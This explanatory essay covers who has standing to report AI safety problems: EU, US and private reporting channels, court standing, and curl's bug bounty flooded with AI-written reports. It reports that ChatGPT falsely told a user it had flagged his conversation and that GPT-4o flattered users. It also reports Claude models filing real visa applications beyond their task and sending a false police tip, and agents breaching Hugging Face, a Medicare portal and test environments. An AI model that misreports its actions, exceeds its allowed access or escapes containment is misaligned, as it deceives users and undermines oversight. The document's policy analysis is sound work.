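# Who should have standing to raise safety alarms about deployed AI models

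## What an alarm is and what standing to raise one includes

An alarm is a report that an AI model in use has caused harm or could cause it. People outside the team that built the model may raise one by writing to the developer, adding an entry to a public database of AI failures, seeking a reward from a bug bounty (a program that pays outsiders for reports of flaws) or complaining to a government agency. A person has standing to raise an alarm through a channel if that channel accepts their reports. Open channels accept reports from anyone, while restricted channels accept them only from a defined group, such as staff, accredited researchers or people who have suffered harm.

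Developers monitor their own products with software that screens conversations as they happen and software that searches the logs later, but these tools miss some problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Cloud service failures tend to leave a trace in the logs, so monitors may well catch a smaller share of harmful conversations than of these incidents. Sidhu and colleagues argue that some harms spread thinly over many people can be detected only if those affected report them.

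### One alarm and five people who might raise it

In March 2025 a woman in Utah complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, about OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. She said that her son was having a delusional breakdown, and that the chatbot was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She said she had not contacted OpenAI because she couldn't find a phone number for it. Gizmodo published her complaint in *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, along with others it obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The FTC had redacted the complaints, and Gizmodo could not verify the individual stories.

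Put generally, her alarm is that ChatGPT confirms and feeds the delusions of people in crisis. She is a relative, but a harmed user could raise the same alarm, and Allan Brooks tried. Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent 300 hours over 21 days with ChatGPT, which kept affirming his belief that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. According to Futurism, he tried to file a report with OpenAI so that the company could fix the behavior for other users. ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told him that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that this detail came out because Steven Adler, an outside researcher who had previously worked on safety at OpenAI, read the whole exchange of nearly a million words.

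OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before an update to GPT-4o that April, some expert testers at the company said the new version's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it because the formal evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. Within days it was clear that the model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them into impulsive acts, and OpenAI rolled the update back.

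The last of the five is a business customer, such as a company that runs a study-help app on OpenAI's model. Its support desk might hear from worried parents and its logs might cover thousands of students, but it couldn't tell whether other apps have the same trouble. More generally, Sidhu and colleagues say that the signs of an incident are often scattered across partner firms, cloud providers and downstream developers, and that nobody sees them all.

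These people would be describing separate events. The mother wrote a month before the April update. In *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), Brooks's story begins on May 6, about a week after the rollback. That suggests the behavior began before the update and continued after it was rolled back, which is hard to tell from any one report. The person harmed is also not well placed to report the harm at the time. Brooks believed what the chatbot told him for about three weeks.

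### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident

People who handle such reports use four words to describe their contents. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that surveys 12 reporting systems and presents a new one, gives definitions that fit the ChatGPT case as follows.

| Term | Definition | The ChatGPT alarm under that term |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviors that allow a breach of a policy, stated or implied, on safety, security or other undesirable effects | The model affirms delusions, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy |
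| Hazard | A set of conditions that may lead to an incident (the safety engineers' word) | The model is live, some of its users are close to a breakdown, and nobody has yet come to harm |
| Vulnerability | The same wording as for a hazard (the security professionals' word) | Someone could exploit the behavior on purpose, say to work on a relative's paranoia through a shared account |
| Incident | A real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations | Brooks's three weeks |

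Flaw is the broadest term and applies whether or not harm has followed. On paper, hazard and vulnerability differ only in which profession uses the term. In practice, the FLARE-AI form separates them with two yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. A flaw that has caused harm is classed as a security incident if an attacker could use it and a real-world incident if not. One that has not yet caused harm is classed as a vulnerability if an attacker could use it and a hazard if not. A further question identifies child sexual abuse material, which the form does not accept and directs to specialist authorities, since possessing the evidence can be a crime.

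Under the written definition, a policy violation alone counts as an incident, so every sycophantic reply in April 2025 was one. This doesn't fit well with the form, which includes a question about harm.

The choice of term matters because reporting channels use these terms to turn reports away. According to the survey by Longpre and colleagues, the security forms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accept only vulnerabilities. Brooks would have had to know that his experience belonged on a different OpenAI form, for objectionable content. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are even harder to report because some definitions of an incident, including the EU AI Act's, mostly require actual harm.

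### Reporting is not suing

In court, standing usually depends on an injury. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI-safety advocate, asked a federal court in 2025 to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted safety measures. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case without deciding whether the products are dangerous. A plaintiff in a US federal court must show an injury that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent. The injury must be traceable to the defendant, and a ruling must be likely to redress it. Hunt had described what AI might do to Hawaii's jobs, tourism and language, but the judge found this too speculative and no more personal to him than to any other resident. An order against OpenAI would also have left its competitors' chatbots running in the state. The court held that Hunt's expertise didn't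 give him standing either. The injury rule exists to screen out "concerned bystanders", a Supreme Court phrase that the judge quoted. The court let Hunt amend most of his claims, and by October OpenAI was again arguing that he had no injury.

Other alarms have failed in the same way. Inside Class Actions describes a suit over Google's Gemini assistant that failed because the plaintiffs listed data Gemini "could have" accessed but none that it had. Potential access is a hazard, and a hazard alone is seldom enough for standing in federal court. Businesses also need particulars. When a law firm sued the AI legal service DoNotPay, the judge would not presume an injury merely because the two might compete, according to the ruling quoted by Tushnet (2023) in *who has standing to challenge robot lawyers?*

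Courts are strict about standing partly because of what they can do for someone who has it. In April 2026 a woman told a California court that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked and hand over his chat logs, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports. Such an order burdens both OpenAI and the man, so it seems reasonable to require that whoever seeks one have something of her own at stake.

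A reporting channel takes in information. Filing a report doesn't lock any account, and it requires little from the developer beyond the time to read it. The reason for the courts' rule therefore doesn't apply, and a channel that admits only injured people needs its own reason. One could reasonably argue that reviewers have limited time, that people who suffered the harm know facts others don't, and that an injury is fairly easy to check for. These are claims about how reporting works in practice, which evidence can support or refute. An injury rule also has a clear drawback, because it would admit Brooks, once he had recovered, but turn away Adler and OpenAI's own testers. Whether it admitted the mother would depend on whose injury counted.

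The courts' reasoning about standing becomes more relevant as the reports made through a channel have greater consequences. If a report could by itself force a product off the market, or earn its author $10,000, requiring some stake or some proof would seem much more sensible.

### Six entitlements

Standing to raise an alarm can include six separate entitlements: to file a report, get an answer, have the report examined, be protected from reprisal, be paid, and publish. Most existing reporting channels grant a few of them.

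Filing is the part of standing that people take for granted, but Brooks did not have even that. He believed he had filed a report, but nobody had received one. Being able to file without having a right to an answer is common. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) observes that several civil-society groups collect reports of many kinds of AI incidents, but that no mechanism commits governments or companies to respond.

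Examining an alarm is a separate step, and it does not guarantee agreement. OpenAI heard and weighed its testers' doubts, then launched anyway. Examination also depends on how many people are available to do it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material it faces.

Protection matters most to people who deliberately search for flaws. A developer's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and a researcher who tests the model thoroughly can break both rules. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, want developers to offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows set rules. Anonymity is a cruder protection, and only 3 of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues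 surveyed allow it.

Very few people who raise alarms are paid. Anthropic's bounty for model-safety flaws is invitation-only, and many AI bounties exclude content problems, so a person with a complaint like Brooks's might file it and have no claim to a reward. People often don't need a channel's permission to publish. In October 2026 the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and publicly called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A channel has a say in publication mainly when the person reporting wants something else from it, such as a bounty or a safe harbor, and accepts a delay in exchange.

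### Four ways to narrow a channel

Wei and Heim's framework for designing AI incident reporting lists seven choices, including who submits reports, who receives them and what type of incident they concern. For standing, the main choices are who may file a report, about what, with what proof, and to whom.

An invite-only bounty limits who can report, and a vulnerabilities-only form limits what they can report. Requiring proof is a less obvious restriction. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for companies, has 4 required fields, while the incident form of the US cybersecurity agency CISA has 18 to 20. Longpre and Appel would like reports about a model's outputs to include statistics on how often the bad output appears. A researcher can produce those statistics, but the mother in Utah could not, so a channel that required them would exclude her as surely as a rule against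 reports from relatives, even if it were officially open to all.

Restricting which alarms each recipient accepts makes reporting harder for people who do not know whose fault the problem is. Each developer's form covers only that developer's systems, but the same flaw often appears in several companies' models. The company with the study-help app may not know whether the problem comes from the model or from its own instructions to the model.

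### Two fields with a longer record

AI reporting channels are new, and most of the evidence on how rules about who can report what work in practice comes from other fields. Drug-safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance, grew out of the thalidomide disaster, in which a drug for nausea in pregnancy was found to cause birth defects only after it went on sale. Britain responded in the 1960s with the Yellow Card Scheme, an adverse-event registry that collects reports of suspected harms and is searched for patterns. Health professionals and members of the public can all file reports without proof of cause. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* (Thorne, Bruggink and colleagues, 2018) gives an estimate that only 10% of serious reactions are reported to the scheme. It also describes how, for established medicines, the scheme limits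 noise by asking only for serious or unexpected reactions, without restricting who can report them. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) argues for a similar system for AI. However, a drug keeps its formula, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year under the same name, so reports about "the same product" may involve different versions.

Software security has a different tradition, coordinated disclosure, which practitioners developed over three decades. The finder of a flaw tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University help when a flaw affects several makers at once, and bug bounties pay people who find flaws. Millions of volunteers have taken part, and Longpre and colleagues cite studies in which outside disclosure improved security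 and made companies issue fixes faster. This tradition also fits AI imperfectly. A security hole generally either works or doesn't, but a language model may reinforce a delusion in one conversation and challenge it in the next, so a reviewer who tries to reproduce a reported problem may see nothing wrong.

### Four tests for an entry rule

The tests are noise, abuse, strategic filing and coverage of non-victim harms. Noise means reports that describe no real problem of the kind the channel is for. The natural measures are the confirmed rate, which is the share of reports that reviewers find do describe such a problem, and the hours reviewers spend on the rest. The FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in about a year, including complaints about trouble canceling subscriptions and about a sick puppy. One person wrote that OpenAI had stolen their "soulprint". That complaint is noise as a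 claim of theft, but it could be among the more useful ones as evidence that a chatbot may be feeding delusions. The confirmed rate therefore depends a good deal on what the reviewer is looking for.

The numbers also suggest that noise was not the FTC's main difficulty. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu cites this alongside the company's figure of 800 million weekly users, and together they imply about 560,000 people a week. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, but even a small fraction of that number is far more than 93 complaints.

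Abuse means filing a report in bad faith to damage the reporting channel or harm someone else. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could flood a system with false reports to distract regulators from real incidents, and that AI agents will get better at making such reports convincing. Requiring reporters to prove their identity might stop some of this, but they would lose their anonymity.

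Strategic filing means filing a report, or holding one back, for some gain other than safety. It differs from abuse in that the report may be true. A competitor has a motive to report a real flaw. The business with the study-help app has a motive to keep quiet about one, since its own customers would hear of it. One of the FTC complainants asked for financial compensation, but that doesn't show whether the harm occurred.

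Non-victim harms are harms or hazards with no injured person who is able and likely to complain. For these, the test of a standing rule is whether it admits anyone who would notice the problem. In April 2025, the people in the trial of OpenAI's sycophantic update liked it and had no injury to report. The only people on record as uneasy before the launch were a few employees who thought the model felt off.

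## Who may file where today

The European Union runs several official channels for alarms about AI, each with its own rule about who may use it. They are based on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, which has taken effect in stages since 2025. The Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model, such as GPT-4o, can do many tasks, and other firms build it into their own products. An AI system is a product that people use, such as ChatGPT or the study-help app. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models and some systems. National regulators called market surveillance authorities oversee the other systems.

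Under the Act, the form a person may fill in depends on which of the two was at fault, a distinction the mother in Utah had no reason to care about.

### The public complaints tool

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets "any natural or legal person" complain if they have grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 85*). A legal person is an organization, such as a company or a charity. The filer doesn't seem to need a personal interest or proof of damage, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded* points out. Tamlyn Hunt could file, even though the court in Hawaii turned him away because he had no injury of his own.

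The complaint must allege that a company broke the Act, and a dangerous product may not break any rule. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, the AI Office's form requires a detailed description of the alleged infringement and the country where the incident occurred. If the family in Utah lived in Belgium, the mother would have to find a rule that ChatGPT had violated. Her best candidate is probably the Act's ban on AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior and cause significant harm. She would be guessing whether the ban covers a model that learned to flatter by accident during training, which is a question for lawyers.

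She would also have to find the right regulator. Under an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, the AI Office alone oversees most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It also has sole oversight of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines, such as YouTube and Google Search. The study-help app runs on OpenAI's model but comes from another company, so a complaint about the app would go to a national authority, even if the same model had given a student the same bad advice. National authorities take complaints from anyone with grounds, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

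National authorities remain responsible for some AI even if one company made both the model and the system. This includes AI for critical infrastructure and the courts, and some systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication that compared the EU's channels, noticed that the tool's page lists fewer such exceptions than the law does. Someone who followed the page could send a complaint about a police system to the wrong office. The AI Office may pass such a complaint on, with the filer's consent.

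Under the amended Act, the AI Office may respond to an Article 85 complaint by using its powers to demand information or inspect premises, even before it opens a formal investigation, but it doesn't have to. The filer gets a reference number, and the Office promises to tell her if the complaint falls outside its remit. A national authority that asks the Office to look into one of these systems is in a stronger position, because the Office must tell the authority within four months whether it will act and, if not, why.

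### Model duties and anonymity

The tool's instructions rule out complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain most of the Act's requirements for model providers. Article 53 covers technical documentation, information for firms that build on a model, copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

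This is a large exclusion for safety alarms. Suppose OpenAI knew that one of its most capable models was feeding delusions and did little about it. The most natural charge would be that it had failed to assess and reduce a risk under Article 55, but the public form doesn't accept that charge. The mother could still complain about ChatGPT as a system. Officials in the same Office that supervises OpenAI's models would read her complaint, and they could pursue the model on their own initiative. So her information might get through, but only if she knew to leave out Article 55, the most relevant part of the law, and the person sorting complaints didn't reject hers as out of scope.

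There may be a way around the exclusion. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, notes that Article 85 doesn't limit complaints to systems. Under that article, people can complain to the "relevant" market surveillance authority, which could mean the authority in the country where they live. That authority would have to take the complaint into account, and under Article 88(2) it may ask the Commission to use its powers over the model's provider if the authority's own work requires this. The Institute says this reading still needs confirmation in practice. Even if it holds, the filer depends on a national regulator choosing to make that request on her behalf.

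The argument for excluding the public is that ordinary users rarely know whether a provider has met its duties. The Institute makes the related point that firms building on a model receive its technical documentation and understand it better than the average person. This is persuasive for Article 53, because a firm that was supposed to receive OpenAI's documentation can tell whether it is complete and a user can't. It is much weaker for the safety duties in Article 55, because a risk that a provider failed to reduce may first appear in someone's home.

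The tool also requires a name and contact details. The Commission says it needs them to assess and handle complaints properly. PPC Land reports that, according to the tool itself, the Office wants them specifically to assess the complainant's standing. That is puzzling because the AI Act article on complaints lets anyone with grounds complain. Software limits can't explain the requirement either. The Commission's separate whistleblower tool lets officials exchange messages with people who never give their names, and the addresses listed in Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* show that both tools run on the same platform.

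A complainant's name lets officials judge how she learned what she alleges. But a complaint about a chatbot and a psychotic episode contains medical details, and many families would hesitate to sign it.

### Channels for customers, insiders and experts

Article 89(2) lets one group of outsiders, downstream providers, file complaints under the model rules. A downstream provider builds an AI system that incorporates a model, usually another company's, as the firm with the study-help app does. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a downstream provider may allege a breach of Articles 53 to 55 by emailing a signed form. It must explain why it qualifies, give reasons for its allegation and supply enough information for the Commission to assess it.

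The definition leaves out many business customers. A school that buys ChatGPT accounts for its teachers has not built a system on the model, so it would have to use the public tool, even if it had seen many troubling conversations. Firms that do qualify can't file anonymously. PPC Land reports that, under the channel's privacy statement, the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after a case closes and the accused company can obtain access to the file. The study-help firm would have to put its name to an accusation against the supplier its product depends on.

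People with a professional connection to the provider of a general-purpose model, or of a system that the AI Office supervises, can report anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Pingen, in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among its intended users. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) adds former employees, and dates the start of legal protection against retaliation to August 2, 2026. The tool also has a wider scope than the public one, since whistleblowers may report breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, according to Latvijas Banka.

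OpenAI's testers would clearly be eligible, but "the model feels slightly off" isn't an allegation that anyone broke the law. They would need to allege something like "the company released this model without properly assessing a risk we had raised". Steven Adler's case is less clear. He might count as a former employee, even though he learned about the problem from Allan Brooks's conversations and not from his job. A researcher with the same evidence who had never worked at OpenAI would have to use the public tool, under her own name, and leave out Articles 53 to 55.

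The scientific panel is the most restricted channel, but it has the lowest bar for what an alarm must contain. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel doesn't have to allege that anyone has broken a rule, but it must give the relevant facts and its reasons.

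Only the panel's members can issue an alert. The Commission appointed 60 independent experts on June 1, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They may not have conflicts of interest with AI providers, and an alert needs a simple majority, which means 31 votes if all 60 count. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. An alert may include information the panel gathered on its own initiative, so Adler could send his evidence to a member. But Article 90 doesn't give him a right to a hearing, and about thirty other experts would also have to find his evidence persuasive. The procedure suits a slow-building danger that specialists can document, but it seems poorly suited to a flaw that appears in one update and affects users within days.

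### What developers must report about themselves

The Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to raise alarms about their own products. Under Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring older models into line. GPT-4o is one of those older models, so the duty would have had little force over the 2025 sycophancy episode even if the harm had occurred in Europe.

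The AI Office has started to use its powers. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). What counts as a serious incident is still in dispute. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) summarizes the definition as death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta think this arguably didn't cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI reported anyway. Herbosch (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026) considers that incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a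 pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with the company.

Article 73 places a similar duty on providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes AI for hiring and for critical infrastructure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, a provider has 15 days to report after it becomes aware of a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or involves a widespread infringement. Providers normally report to the national authority where the incident happened, or to the AI Office if it supervises the system.

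It is unclear how much of this duty applies today. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists it as in force since August 2, 2026. But the same amendment that widened the AI Office's role postponed the section of the Act that defines which systems are high-risk. That section starts to apply on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, providers have a duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems without a definition in effect, and an authority that tried to punish a late report could expect the provider to contest whether the duty applied.

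These duties matter to outsiders because a user's report can make a provider aware of an incident. The report could therefore start a legal deadline, even though the user has no standing under Article 73. This only helps if the report reaches somebody who recognizes what it describes. Companies can also have trouble directing their own reports. Fischer and Presta recount that when an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company waited a month and then told the government by emailing a general public inbox.

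### Routes in the United States

No federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Publicly traded companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and state laws require notice when personal data leaks, but neither requirement covers an alarm about a chatbot's effect on its users.

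California comes closest to having a public channel for AI alarms. SB 53, its law on the most capable models, requires their developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also directs the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for members of the public to report these incidents. A filer must give the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. The Office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public.

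The definition keeps most alarms out. The statute recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning a danger of the kind that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident;
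- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT fit none of these categories. ChatGPT deceived him about having flagged the conversation, but he was a user, not its developer, and the result was not catastrophic in the statute's sense. Fischer and Presta observe that even the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments have not clearly met the definition. California therefore has an open channel for a kind of event that has rarely, if ever, occurred. That may be sensible for an emergency agency, which presumably does not want to sort complaints about chatbots, but it means the public's right to file there has little practical value for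 most people who notice something wrong.

New York and Illinois will follow at the beginning of 2027. Their laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315, shorten the developer's deadline to 72 hours and use essentially the same definition, according to Fischer and Presta. The ChatGPT alarm would fall outside these laws too.

The federal government is building a reporting system that is wider in one respect, because it covers incidents even when no one outside the company is affected. In October 2026 a White House task force told AI developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes this instruction and a set of voluntary practices that three federal agencies published the next day. The practices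 define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. They also cover near misses and create channels for sharing both kinds of event with the agencies.

In Hoefer's example, a Claude model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. No one was hurt and the department processed none of the applications, so a rule that required a victim would have missed what looks much like a control incident.

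However, developers are the ones expected to report. The task force asked for a process for labs to flag incidents, and the agencies wrote their practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. Developers are a reasonable place to start because they can see their own logs, but they don't always look in time. Another Claude model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia in July 2026, and Anthropic noticed it only in late September. The police had the tip all along but had no reason to suspect an AI had written it.

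The remaining option is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), where the mother in Utah filed her complaint. The FTC accepts complaints from anyone about almost any business, whether the problem is a vulnerability or an incident. It uses them to look for patterns and support enforcement, but doesn't resolve individual cases. Its authority covers unfair or deceptive business practices, which Merken and Scarcella explain could include misleading the public about how safe an AI system is. The mother's complaint could help the FTC if it showed that OpenAI had made false claims about its safeguards, but the agency has no particular duty to act on a warning that a model confirms delusions.

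### Twelve forms compared

Developers, security coordinators and incident databases run their own reporting forms, either outside government or closely connected to it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 such systems, including one at CISA. In the table, "publication" means that the system lets the filer disclose the problem publicly, and "coordination" means that it works with other organizations on the reports it receives.

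| Form | Accepts | Anonymity | Publication | Coordination | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on the bounty platform HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Google's AI bounty | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes | 8–9 |
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | No | No | No | 6–9 |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | 13 |
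| CISA | Security incidents | No | No | Yes | 18–20 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI | All incidents | No | No | Yes | 15 |
| AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities, hazards | No | Yes | No | 6 |
| Mozilla's 0DIN, a bounty for generative AI | Vulnerabilities, hazards, some incidents | No | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | Yes | Yes | No | 7 |
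| AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | No | Yes | No | 9 |
| OECD, an intergovernmental body | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | No | Yes | Yes | 7 |

Three of the 12 allow anonymity, nine allow publication and eight coordinate with others. Only Anthropic's form and the CERT Coordination Center's do all three, and both accept only vulnerabilities. OpenAI's content form, the right one for reporting Brooks's experience, is the only one that does none of them. Someone who finds a way to steal data from a chatbot therefore gets better terms than someone whose relative has lost touch with reality while using it. Much of the difference is probably because people in security have had decades to work out what to offer those who find flaws.

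Five of the forms accept reports of hazards, where a model is likely to hurt someone but has not yet done so. No developer runs any of these forms. A person can report a hazard to a database, but AVID, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC do not coordinate with other organizations, so the warning may never reach the company that could fix the model. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

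A form's openness doesn't determine how many fields it requires. The AI Incident Database takes nearly everything and asks for 7, whereas CISA takes one category and asks for up to 20. Among the 49 experts Longpre and colleagues consulted, people who file reports wanted short forms, and people who receive them wanted complete ones. Even long forms can miss what a reviewer needs. Most ask for the model's name but not its version, or whether the person reached it through a website or another company's product. The study-help firm would know these details, but the mother might not.

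Many people never reach a reporting form. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about existing reporting options, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's, or could not tell which applied to a given flaw. If specialists have this trouble, a written right to file will do little for a relative who has only just learned that such forms exist.

### The five filers against the official routes

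The table below applies the official rules to the ChatGPT alarm, with the EU rows based on the assumption that the events took place in Europe. An alarm can be ineligible either because of who files it or because it falls outside the channel's definitions. Designers should treat these as separate problems, because allowing more people to file doesn't help if the definitions exclude the alarm itself.

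| Route | Admitted | Refused | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU complaints tool (Article 85) | All five | Nobody, as a person | Each must give a name and allege a breach of the Act outside Articles 53 to 55 |
| EU downstream providers' channel (Article 89(2)) | The study-help firm | The mother, Brooks, Adler, OpenAI's testers | They have not built a system on the model |
| EU whistleblower tool | OpenAI's testers; perhaps Adler, as a former employee | The mother, Brooks; probably the study-help firm | No professional connection to OpenAI, or only a customer's |
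| EU scientific panel (Article 90) | None | All five | Only a majority of the panel can issue an alert |
| EU providers' duty (Articles 55 and 73) | None; the duty is OpenAI's | All five | They can only tell OpenAI, which must decide whether the event is a serious incident |
| California's Office of Emergency Services (SB 53) | All five | This alarm, whoever files it | Feeding delusions is not a critical safety incident, and the Office need not review public reports |
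| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | The duty to report is OpenAI's | This alarm, whoever raises it | Essentially California's definition |
| Federal process under design | None; it is meant for developers | All five, acting for themselves | Labs report, and sycophancy is not a control incident |
| FTC consumer complaint | All five | Nobody | The FTC looks for unfair or deceptive practices and does not resolve individual complaints |

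## What bug bounties show about open filing

Bug bounties have paid strangers to report flaws for many years, so they provide some of the best evidence on what it takes to run an open channel. One of the best documented is the bounty for curl, a free tool for moving data over the internet that is found in most phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, publishes the project's figures and records his changes of mind on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, and in weekly emails.

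### From report to payment

Researchers who thought they had found a flaw in curl reported it through a form on the bounty platform HackerOne. At first, only the researcher and curl's security team could read the report. The team confirmed that a human had seen it, then either accepted it or explained why not. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets out these steps. If the flaw was real, the team rated its severity, wrote a fix, worked out when the mistake had entered the code, and published an advisory with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalog. Once the team had closed the report and made it public, the researcher could claim a reward from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies paid into. The amount depended on the flaw's severity, according to daniel.haxx.se.

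Rejected reports earned no bounty, but reviewing them still took time. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that a report occupied three or four of the team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues might have three hours a week for it, and one bad report could take up all three.

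The time it takes to find a real flaw therefore depends heavily on what share of reports are real. If 15% are real, the team reads about seven reports to find one, which takes 10 to 80 hours. If 5% are real, it reads 20, which takes 30 to 240 hours.

### How curl's bounty ended

The bounty opened in April 2019 and worked well for about five years. During that time, somewhat more than 15% of reports identified real vulnerabilities. By the end it had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000, or roughly $1,150 each, according to the closing announcement on daniel.haxx.se.

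Report quality began to slip in the second half of 2024, and in 2025 the share of reports confirmed fell below 5%. Some filers were sending in whatever a chatbot had told them. In the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg examines one of these reports, which he called "AI slop". The supposedly faulty function doesn't exist, the crash never happens, and the debugging session that supposedly recorded it is made up.

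By July 2025, about 20% of the year's reports were recognizable AI slop and about 5% were valid. Most of the rest were presumably invalid too. They weren't obviously AI-generated, though Stenberg suspected AI was behind many of them. Even a perfect filter for obvious AI text would therefore have left the team with most of the invalid reports.

Stenberg thought AI had misled many of these people into believing they were helping. Others struck him as acting in bad faith, since they argued at length that a minor finding was critical and rarely offered to help fix it.

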